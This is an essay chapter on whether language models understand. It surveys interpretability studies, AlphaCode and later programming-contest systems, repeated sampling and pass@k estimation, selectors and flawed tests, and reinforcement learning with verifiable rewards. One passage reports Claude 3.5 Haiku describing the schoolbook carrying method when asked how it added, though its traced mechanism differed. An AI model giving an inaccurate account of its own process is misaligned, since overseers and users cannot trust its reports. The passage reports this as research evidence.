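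The regularities a model learns may still be shallow. Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that it succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The procedure is the same in both cases, so a system that carried it out would do equally well on both. GPT-4 must have relied on patterns in what people usually write. OpenAI's o1, a later model trained to reason at length before it answers, was much more accurate on such tasks, but a follow-up study by McCoy and colleagues found that it too did better when the answer was probable.

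### Looking inside the models

Block thought we would need to look inside a system to know whether it was intelligent, and interpretability research now tries to do this for neural networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that both stored answers and learned a general method for computing them. The researchers trained it to add two whole numbers below 113 and give the remainder after division by 113, showing it the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right and almost all of the others wrong, as a lookup table would. After much more training, it began to get the others right too. The researchers analysed its internal calculations and found that it had learned to represent each number as an angle and to add the numbers by combining rotations.

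The network gave the same answers on its training pairs before and after this change, but it produced them in quite different ways. This illustrates Block's point with a network small enough to run on a laptop. Shieber's point also holds, because anyone could detect the difference by testing the network on other pairs, without looking inside it.

Large models are much harder to analyse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed particular prompts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then used it to produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. A stored answer to the whole question would not have changed, so the model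 was combining two facts.

The model's method for adding 36 and 59 combined two pathways. One estimated the size of the sum, while the other found the last digit with what the researchers call "lookup table" features, which in effect stored the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The same features were active in other tasks that required that sum, such as working out the year in which a journal volume appeared. A small table used in this general way is nothing like a list of conversations, and people who know their addition tables by heart do something similar. When asked how it had found the answer, however, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. If understanding means grasping why one's method works, this wrong account is evidence against understanding in this case, although people also often misdescribe how they reached an answer.

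Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also analysed a simplified substitute for the model, so they had to confirm their findings by intervening in the model itself, as they did with Texas. By late 2026 researchers could identify the mechanism behind some individual answers, but nobody could say what share of a large model's ordinary conversation comes from memorised text, shallow regularities or more general computation.

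Even a complete description of how a language model works would not settle whether it thinks, because Block never specified what a machine needs beyond table lookup. He asked for a certain "richness" of information processing, suggested that it might involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and admitted that he wished he could say more. His argument needed only one machine that clearly lacked this richness. Language models are not such a clear case, so we would need an account of what the richness is to classify them.

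## Programming contests, from AlphaCode's million samples to a few submissions

A programming contest sets new problems, so a machine can't solve them with stored answers alone. Competitors usually have about three hours for five to ten problems. Each problem describes a task in about a page of English, followed by an example input or two with the correct output. Competitors send their programs to a server, which runs them on hidden tests and reports whether they passed. The server also counts submissions, so we know how many tries the judges saw for each success.

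### How AlphaCode picked ten programs out of a million

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to hold its own against people in such contests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on about 13,000 older contest problems, with people's correct and incorrect solutions. For each new problem the system went through four steps:

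1. It generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them differ from one another, the researchers attached random topic labels and difficulty ratings to the problem.
2. It ran every program on the example inputs and discarded those that gave a wrong output. This removed about 99% of them, which could still leave thousands.
3. It ran the survivors on further inputs that a second model had invented, and grouped the programs whose outputs agreed. Nobody knew the correct outputs for these inputs. But correct programs tend to behave alike, while there are many ways to be wrong, so the largest groups were the most promising.
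4. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

In one of the problems, "Backspace", the program must decide whether someone who types a string s, but presses backspace in place of some of its letters, can end up with a string t. AlphaCode's solution, about 25 lines of Python, compares the two strings from the end. If the last letters match, it removes both. If they don't, the typist must have pressed backspace instead of the last letter of s, which also deleted the letter before it, so the program removes two letters from s. The answer is yes if this uses up all of t.

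Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode in simulations of ten contests from December 2021 on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, a little below the middle, and made 2.4 submissions per solved problem. With no limit on submissions, it ranked in the top 48.8% and made 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

On a separate set of 117 problems, the best version solved 21.0% with 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Those gains depended entirely on the selector. When the researchers submitted ten samples at random, generating more samples did not raise the solve rate, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no more likely to be correct than the first ten.

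### Trained monkeys or a talking dog

In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) called the system astonishing but found "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet" in it. He thought DeepMind had trained the monkeys remarkably well but still needed a great many of them.

A one-in-a-million success takes about 20 bits of luck. A monkey typing uniformly at random on 27 keys needs about the same luck to hit a given four-letter word, which has a chance of one in 531,441. The solution to "Backspace" is several hundred characters long. The comparison is loose because many other programs would also have solved the problem, but nearly everything in a successful program came from the training and the problem statement rather than from the number of attempts.

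Davis thought it reasonable to expect the number of samples to grow exponentially with program length. If AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve a third of the problems with 20-line programs, then a 200-line program, a standard assignment for second-year students, might well take 10^60, though he added that one could not be sure without testing it. This estimate treats the longer program as ten blocks of 20 lines, each with an independent 10^−6 probability of being right, so the probability that all ten are right is (10^−6)^10, or 10^−60. That is equivalent to each line being right about half the time, since (1/2)^20 is about one in a million.

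The starting figure is too pessimistic for most of what AlphaCode solved. It solved 21% of the problems with 1,000 samples, so about three fifths of its successes needed no more than that. But one success in 1,000 per block still gives a hopeless 10^30 samples for 200 lines. The prediction depends on assuming that the blocks succeed independently and that nobody can tell a good block from a bad one until the whole program is finished. If each block had its own test, as each dial of the clicking safe does, ten blocks at a million samples each would take about ten million samples in all.

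Another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, considered the same facts in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English* and was more impressed. He acknowledged that AlphaCode discards nearly all of its million candidates and solves only about a third of the problems. But compared with the AI of his student days, AlphaCode seemed to him like a dog that had begun to converse in English while onlookers complained about its grammar.

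Aaronson had worked through the contest problems himself, including one about singers who tour a circle of towns. The problem reduces to n equations in n unknowns, whose coefficients are the numbers 1 to n, shifted one place along in each successive equation. The textbook method for solving them takes a number of steps proportional to n^3. It is faster to add up all the equations, which gives the sum of the unknowns, and then subtract each equation from the next, which gives n times one unknown minus that sum. AlphaCode found a solution of this kind, which takes a number of steps proportional to n.

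After a colleague pointed out that a million samples is roughly exponential in the number of lines of code, Aaronson compared AlphaCode to a quantum computer without error correction. Such a machine does something far from trivial, but its signal fades exponentially with the number of instructions, so the calculation must be repeated exponentially many times to recover the answer. This matches Davis's prediction. The comparison also suggests that correcting errors along the way could remove the limit, as it does for a quantum computer.

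Davis also predicted that AlphaCode's success rate would drop by a factor of about 100 without the example inputs and outputs it used to select programs, though people can usually solve a contest problem without them. His estimate is about right for a single submission. On the problems that the largest model solved, about 1.5% of its samples passed the examples, so a program picked at random was about 70 times less likely to be correct than one picked after filtering.

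The share of problems solved may not fall that far, because on easy problems several of ten unfiltered programs may be correct. On the hardest problems of an older collection, OpenAI's Codex model solved 0.09% with five unfiltered attempts and 3.08% when it used the examples to choose five programs from 1,000. A small version of AlphaCode solved 7.06% without filtering and 7.75% when choosing from 50,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because Li and colleagues estimate that 60% of the solutions that pass this collection's tests are wrong. Still, they suggest that a better generator depends less on the filter.

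Davis also noted that people had written the filtering code. The contest's authors supplied the examples, so most of the selector's information about the problem came from outside the model.

### OpenAI's o1 with 50 submissions and with 10,000

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1. A version with extra training in programming took part in that year's International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and they earn points for each part of a problem that a program solves. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three scores for the same model:

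| Submissions per problem | How the system chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | at random from its samples | 156 on average |
| 50 | by example tests, its own tests and a learned score | 213 |
| 10,000 | no choice needed | 362.14 |

The system's 213 points placed it in the 49th percentile, while 362.14 would have been just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI says the higher score was achieved without any selection strategy. That is true of its own system, but the olympiad's hidden tests then selected the correct programs. Because every correct program passes those tests, 362.14 is the score a perfect selector would have achieved with the same samples. Choosing at random would have scored 206 points less, and the system's own selector recovered 57 of those points.

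*The GPT Era Is Already Ending*, a December 2024 article in The Atlantic, quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, describing this approach as a return to "a million monkeys typing for a million years". The article also says that o1 beat most human contestants only when it had 10,000 submissions instead of 50. That is barely correct and gives the wrong impression. Under the human rules, the system placed almost exactly in the middle of the field, and with 10,000 submissions it scored high enough for a gold medal, which only about one in twelve contestants wins.

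Bender's image also overstates what many random attempts can do. In a million years, a million typists hitting keys uniformly at random could probably produce a given phrase of only about 14 characters. Her argument is stronger for the 149 points the system gained by going from 50 chosen submissions to 10,000, because that gain came from the number of attempts and from a selector that no contestant may use so freely.

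### Contest results since o1

El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, gave the same olympiad problems to o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. For each problem, they sampled 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate. The selection didn't depend on what the programs did, yet o3 scored 395.64, more than its predecessor had with 10,000 submissions.

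By then the model was doing much of the selecting itself. When a fast program was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second one that was slow but simple, and compared their outputs on small inputs. In one case it ran both programs on random strings of up to four letters and looked for a mismatch. This method of checking emerged in training that rewarded the model for solving problems, without engineers having designed it.

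| System and contest | Programs generated per problem | Submissions per problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, Codeforces 2021 | up to a million | up to 10 | top 54.3% on average |
| Special version of o1, IOI 2024 | 10,000 or more | up to 50 | 213 of 600 |
| o3, IOI 2024 problems | 1,024 | up to 50 | 395.64 of 600 |
| OpenAI ensemble, ICPC 2025 | undisclosed | 1 for eleven problems, 9 for the last | 12 of 12 problems |
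| Ultra-CC, IOI 2026 | 1,800 | up to 50 | 535.4 of 600 |

The ICPC world finals give teams of three university students five hours to solve 12 problems, with pass/fail feedback. OpenAI's entry solved 11 problems on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth, according to Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025). The best human team solved 11. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, both GPT-5 and an experimental model generated candidates, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The models could also run their code before submitting it, so they may have discarded many programs before a single correct submission.

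Google's system solved 10 of the 12 problems at the same contest, including one that no university team solved. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) explains that several copies of the model each propose a solution, test it, and then revise it using all the attempts. At the IOI the same summer, an OpenAI system working under the usual limit of 50 submissions came sixth against 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. This time OpenAI had not trained a model specially for the olympiad.

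In 2026 AI systems overtook the best human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* describes an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, where OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human finalist. The system had solved earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour, but in this match several attempts at two of the problems failed, and it took about three hours to solve the first of those two.

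Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) give a much fuller account of their IOI 2026 entry in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They ran it unofficially during the contest, under the contest's limits on time and submissions. Their model, Ultra-CC, scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. For each problem, the model generated 200 programs, submitted ten that differed as much as possible, and received the points for each part of the problem. It then generated 200 more after being shown the best earlier programs and their scores. After four such rounds, it generated a final 1,000 programs and chose the last ten submissions using tests it had written itself.

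A single good result might have been lucky, but five further runs of a simpler version averaged 521.72 and never scored below 495.

The method also produced larger gains with graded feedback than with pass/fail feedback. On the 2025 olympiad, whose judges award partial points, five rounds of ten submissions raised a general version of Ultra-CC from 343.9 to 502.0 points. On that year's ICPC problems, where a program passes or fails, its average rose only from 9.0 to 9.6 problems solved and stopped improving after two rounds. This may be partly because it had fewer ICPC problems left to solve, but Ficek and colleagues also suspect that pass/fail feedback gave the model less useful information.

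### How Davis's predictions turned out

Contest programs have remained fairly short, so they provide little evidence about the prediction of 10^60 samples. El-Kishky and colleagues also tested o1 on 65 software projects of the kind that companies set, most of which span several files. It completed 63.92% on the first attempt. The projects had no public tests, so this result also counts against the second prediction, at least for o1.

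In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a much longer program, a C compiler of about 100,000 lines, in nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. If each 20-line block independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being right, it would take about 10^30,000 samples of the whole program to get one that was right.

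One reason for the gap is that the figure of 10^60 assumes each line is right half the time. If each line is right 99.9% of the time, a 200-line program has an 82% chance of being correct, but a 100,000-line program still has almost none. The other reason is that the agents did not have to get everything right at once. They had large suites of tests for separate features of the language, and when the kernel failed to run, Carlini let them compile most of its files with an established compiler and only the rest with their own. If the kernel then worked, the fault lay in the files compiled with the established compiler. Like the clicking safe, these tests gave feedback on parts of the solution, which in Aaronson's terms is error correction.

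Davis may have been right about AlphaCode itself, which wrote each program from start to finish without running it. Nobody has shown that it could produce 200 correct lines with any practical number of samples. But it was a mistake to read his calculation as a limit on language models in general, because Li and colleagues had already observed that better models reach the same solve rate with exponentially fewer samples.

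The second prediction is harder to judge from contests, because the problem statement still contains the examples and a reasoning model can use them as it works. But El-Kishky and colleagues measured what an external filter added to the special version of o1. Without the filter, the model's Codeforces rating was 1807, better than 93% of competitors. Rejecting programs that failed the examples raised it to 2092, better than 96%. The model was therefore a strong competitor even without the filter, as Davis had said people are.

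### The attempts that a judge does not see

If a system succeeds with few submissions, the judge's tests can't have picked a winner from a great mass of guesses. But the system may still have made many attempts before submitting. o1 learned in training to try a different approach when the current one isn't working, and it does this before it submits anything. Ficek and colleagues used up to 760 graphics processors during the olympiad, and they describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not with equal resources.

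The amount of text a system generates is a fairer measure of its search than the number of attempts. AlphaCode's programs could be at most 768 tokens long, so a million of them came to at most 768 million tokens. Ultra-CC made 1,800 attempts per problem. On the previous year's olympiad it wrote about 84,000 tokens per attempt, most of them reasoning, and at that length 1,800 attempts come to about 150 million tokens. From AlphaCode to Ultra-CC, the number of attempts fell by a factor of more than 500 but the amount of text fell by a factor of about five at most, which means that much of the search now took place within each attempt.

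Search inside an attempt differs from a million separate guesses because each step can use what the previous ones found. It is closer to what Newell, Shaw and Simon thought every problem solver does, openly or in the head. Someone who tries six approaches on paper before handing in the seventh has also searched, and we don't usually conclude that they don't understand the problem. So the argument from numbers still fails when the search is hidden. But hidden search weakens the argument from improbability, because counting only the first submission leaves out most of the model's attempts.

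The change in who does the selecting seems to me[...]

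## The Large Language Monkeys experiment with ten thousand samples per problem

AlphaCode made its million attempts at one kind of problem, and its designers deliberately varied them. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured what ordinary language models gain from repetition alone. The title alludes to the infinite monkey theorem, which the experiment closely resembles. Every attempt starts from the same instructions, and none can use what earlier attempts found. The attempts differ only because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns.

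Others had tried repeated sampling before. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short Python exercises with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. Brown and colleagues were the first to measure the effect systematically across several kinds of task, and they used far more attempts.

| Benchmark | Task | Problems | Attempts per problem | What counts as a success |
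|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school arithmetic in words | 128 | 10,000 | the final answer matches the key |
| MATH | harder competition mathematics | 128 | 10,000 | the final answer matches the key |
| MiniF2F-MATH | formal proofs | 130 | 10,000 | the proof checker Lean accepts the proof |
| CodeContests | programming contests | 140 | 10,000 | the program passes hidden tests |
| SWE-bench Lite | reported faults in real software | 300 | 250 | the repaired software passes its tests |

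### Estimating pass@k

The obvious estimate of pass@k is too low on average. It puts the observed success rate, c correct attempts out of N, into the formula for independent attempts, which gives 1 − (1 − c/N)^k. If a model solves a problem half the time, for example, its true pass@2 is 75%. If we estimate it from two attempts, there is a 1/4 chance that both fail and the estimate is 0%, a 1/2 chance that one succeeds and it is 75%, and a 1/4 chance that both succeed and it is 100%. The average estimate is therefore 62.5%.

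Brown and colleagues used an unbiased formula from Chen and colleagues. It gives the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the N without replacement, include at least one correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In the example above, this estimate is 100% whenever either attempt succeeds, which happens 75% of the time, so its average is right. If a model makes ten attempts and two are correct, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and 56 of these contain no correct attempt. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 64/120, or about 53%, where the obvious formula gives 49%. The coverage of a benchmark is the average of these estimates over its problems.

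### Large gains, but none for Pythia on contest problems

Coverage rose for almost every model. On CodeContests, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of the problems for about $11 in total, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51.

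These scores are now out of date. By January 2025, OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of problems that people had checked for solvability. The comparison between 56% and 43% also favored repeated sampling, because the benchmark's own tests picked out the correct repair among the 250 attempts. A programmer with a new fault report usually has no such tests yet. Both the 56% and o1's olympiad score with 10,000 submissions depend on letting the grader choose among the attempts.

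A model's successes can be spread very unevenly across problems, as Gemma-2B's were. About 280 of its 1.4 million programs (0.02%) were correct, and all of them were for ten of the 140 problems. If every problem had been equally hard for it, 10,000 attempts at each would have solved about 86% of them.

The eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, wrote about 11 million programs between them and solved none of the contest problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia was trained on less code than Llama and Gemma.

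This does not contradict the theorem, which promises success only in the long run. A model with a 3 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem would fail 10,000 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so Pythia's chance on any given problem was probably lower than that and may have been zero. For the contest problems, Brown and colleagues used a common setting that drops the least likely tokens at every step, roughly the last 5% of the probability. If every correct program a model could write needs one of those dropped tokens somewhere, then the model, like a monkey whose typewriter lacks the letter E, will fail however many samples it draws.

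On MATH, by contrast, Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57%. The answer to a MATH problem is often a short number, which a weak model may guess, whereas a contest program has to be right throughout. So how much 10,000 attempts help can depend on the task, even within the same family of models, and on some tasks they don't help at all.

### Why coverage follows a power law

For any single problem, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Doubling the number of attempts squares this probability, so a 10% chance of failure becomes 1% and then 0.01%. Coverage of a whole benchmark improves much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that the coverage c after k attempts often fits the formula

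log c ≈ a × k^b,

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the benchmark. When coverage is high, −log c is close to the share of problems still unsolved. Each doubling of the attempts then reduces that share by a constant factor, say a third, instead of squaring it. A relation of this kind is a power law. The fit was good for most models and tasks but visibly poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

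Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They looked at the Pythia models' results on each MATH problem separately and found the exponential decline that the theory predicts. The power law appears only in the average across problems, because the problems differ so much in difficulty.

If a benchmark has four equal groups of problems, and a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is 1 in 10 in the first group, 1 in 100 in the second, 1 in 1,000 in the third and 1 in 10,000 in the fourth, then the model will solve about 19% of the problems with ten attempts at each, 43% with 100, 68% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts solves most of the problems left in one group and many in the next, so it adds about the same number of percentage points. Brown and colleagues saw nearly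 this pattern with the Llama and Gemma models.

After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a success probability below about 1/k. Suppose that, for small x, the share of problems with a success probability below x is proportional to x^d. Then the unsolved share after k attempts is roughly proportional to (1/k)^d, which is a power law. If d is 1/2, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts, and if d is 1/4, it takes sixteen times as many. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a power law of this kind can arise only if the very hard problems are distributed in this way.

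The model is the same on its last attempt as on its first, although a smooth curve that keeps rising over 10,000 attempts can look like learning. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this with a small Llama model that made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems in five separate sessions. Its success rate on a given problem hardly varied between sessions beyond what chance would produce. The monkey's arithmetic therefore describes repeated sampling from a fixed model well when applied to one problem at a time.

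A better model changes p instead. Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale and found that models of the same family produced curves of much the same shape, shifted sideways. A stronger model therefore performs like a weaker one from the same family that gets some fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts.

### Correct answers that a vote cannot find

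A user wants one answer, not 10,000. A proof checker can pick out a valid formal proof, but picking out a correct answer to a GSM8K or MATH problem takes the answer key, which a real user doesn't have. Brown and colleagues tried three substitutes for the key. They chose the most common answer, the answer that a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) rated highest, or the winner of a vote weighted by those ratings.

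For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. Among the methods for choosing an answer without an automatic checker, the one that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy. With 10,000 attempts, the model produced a correct answer at least once for 126 of the 128 problems, but this method chose a correct answer for 53.

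A vote stops improving because, with enough attempts, it settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, while its other answers are scattered. As the attempts increase, coverage approaches 100%, but the chance that the vote is right falls from 30% toward zero. Bay and Yearick prove that, over a whole benchmark, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

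Voting still improves accuracy. The small Llama model that Bay and Yearick studied was right about 27% of the time with one attempt and 45% of the time with a vote, which stopped improving after about 64 attempts. The model solved only 20% of the problems in more than half of its attempts. On many of the others, the right answer won without a majority because the wrong attempts gave different answers. A vote needs no outside knowledge of the answer, but it can only pick the answer the model gives most often, so its accuracy was well below the experiment's coverage of 88%.

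### Tests that pass wrong programs

Software tests are more like a proof checker than voting is, but they can reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. Of the 122 CodeContests problems that came with known correct Python solutions, 35 had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions. Some tests accepted only one particular output when the problem allowed several. On SWE-bench Lite, 34 of the 300 problems had tests that could pass a repair on one run and fail it on the next. Brown and colleagues ran those tests 11 times and took the majority result, and they got similar scores when they excluded the 34 problems.

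A test that wrongly rejects some correct programs usually just makes the search longer. Wrongly accepting incorrect programs does more harm because extra attempts cannot correct this error, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are correct, and the tests pass all of these but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the tests would accept all 100 correct programs and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 34% of the accepted programs would be correct.

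Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that submits one accepted attempt at random. If a is the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all, then the submitted answer is right with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are right, and the second is the chance that the selector accepts at least one of N attempts. In the example, a is 0.01 and s is 0.0298.

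| Attempts | Coverage | Chance that the submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 34% |

With few attempts, the flawed tests do nearly as well as perfect ones. Beyond about a hundred attempts, coverage keeps rising but the system barely improves.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on two sets of short Python exercises, the set that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex and another called MBPP. They used the original tests as the selector and a much larger set of tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct. In one exercise, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program picked them out but also rounded each one down to a whole number. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

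The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts checked by the original tests, because their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's programs were before any testing. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that the weaker models' "true understanding" of the tasks is worse. The experiment does not test this directly, but it does show that two programs can pass the same tests and still handle untested inputs differently. A programmer who understood the task would be less likely to round the numbers.

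Iyengar found that the tests are more likely to pass a wrong program if it comes from a stronger model. The programs accepted from a stronger model can still be more reliable, because fewer of its programs are wrong to begin with. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass. About 31% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's.

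Extra attempts can do harm when wrong answers are damaging. Stroebl and colleagues show this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. It treats 58% of the exercises as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests reject three quarters of the wrong programs. If they reject the first program, the probability that the exercise is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and on hard exercises about 63% of the programs that pass are wrong. If a wrong program does as much damage as a right one does good, a third attempt would do more harm than good on average. In their experiments too, the best number of attempts was often below ten, although it depended heavily on the model and on how much damage an error was assumed to do.

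This limit does not apply to a proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof. It also does not apply in the same way to a selector that gets stricter during the search, for instance by adding new tests.

### Better selectors since 2024

Several of the same researchers later built *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a system that chooses among its own answers. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write ten candidate repairs for each problem in SWE-bench Verified, along with tests for them. The system used those tests to narrow the candidates to three, and the model then wrote more tests to choose between them. At least one of the ten repairs was correct for 69.8% of the problems. Picking one at random would have solved 45.8%, and the system solved 57.4%, so it achieved about half the improvement that a perfect selector would have. The same model supplied both the attempts and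 most of the selection, which makes it harder to credit the success to an outside judge, although the system still got feedback on whether the repairs worked by running the code.

Another approach is to combine many unreliable selectors, as *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) does with 33 reward models and AI judges. This works best if the selectors make different mistakes, but often they don't. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. If most judges accept a wrong answer, adding more judges only makes that answer look more likely to be correct.

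The difficulty persists with newer models and quite different tasks. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the right place to click on a computer screen. With eight attempts, a perfect selector would have raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points over the model's single most likely answer. Choosing the most central of the eight proposed locations changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points. As with the vote, correct attempts were often too rare for this method to pick them out.

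### Whether the correct answers were lucky

A model that makes 10,000 attempts at an arithmetic problem could reach the right number by accident. To check whether this had happened, Brown and colleagues read 105 reasoning chains (the working a model writes out before its final answer) from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers on GSM8K. They took three chains per problem and deliberately included many problems that the model seldom solved.

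| How often the model solved the problem | Chains read | Valid | Invalid | Answer key wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% of attempts | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 105 chains, 96 (91%) were valid. Three of the invalid ones were for a problem about a father's bets on horse races. The answer key gives his average loss as $3, but the correct figure is $3.50. The smaller model sometimes answered $3 and was scored as correct, because coverage measures agreement with the selector, which here was the faulty answer key. The larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, never answered $3 in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem it failed.

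The result is strong evidence against luck for this model on these problems. A wild guess may hit the right number, but it is unlikely to come with several correct steps that lead there. Because the reasoning behind a rare correct answer is usually sound, a good selector could have used it to identify the answer even when a vote would ignore it.

Valid chains of reasoning do not show that the model understood the problems. A chain can be valid without describing how the model reached its answer, and Claude's account of its own addition did not describe how it added. The check also covered only successful attempts. On the hardest problems, at least nine attempts in ten failed, so the model was not reliable there even though its reasoning was good when it succeeded. The model and a dependable checker together could be reliable. A student who solved such a problem once in twenty tries might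 understand the idea but be careless, or might have stumbled on the right steps, and we would want to see the nineteen failures before deciding.

The result does not carry over to weaker models either. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) inspected ten correct answers by Pythia-12B to MATH problems and found that nine had invalid reasoning. In one problem, two cyclists ride toward each other from 13 miles apart, and the question is how far one of them has gone when they meet. The model multiplied 2 by 5 for no stated reason, wrote the equation 10 = 4x, and concluded that x was 5, which matches the correct answer of 5 miles.

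## Training a model on its own successful attempts

In the Large Language Monkeys experiment, a model's ten-thousandth attempt at a problem was no more likely to succeed than its first, because the model did not change between attempts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes this limit by using the checked attempts to adjust the model, so that whatever led to a correct answer becomes more probable. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 owe much of their ability to this kind of training.

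### How the training works

The training starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and a set of problems whose answers a program can check. It then repeats a cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem, often eight or sixteen.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, usually by comparing the final result with a key or by running software tests.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the average for that problem.
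4. It adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that the tokens in above-average answers become more probable and those in below-average answers less so.
5. The adjusted model goes on to new problems, and the cycle continues for hundreds of steps or more.

In the most common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), step 3 subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

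In an idealised version of this process, each round multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is two and the model starts by solving a problem once in 100 attempts, so the odds are 1 to 99. After ten rounds the odds are 1,024 to 99, and the model succeeds 91% of the time. If the initial probability is exactly zero, it stays at zero.

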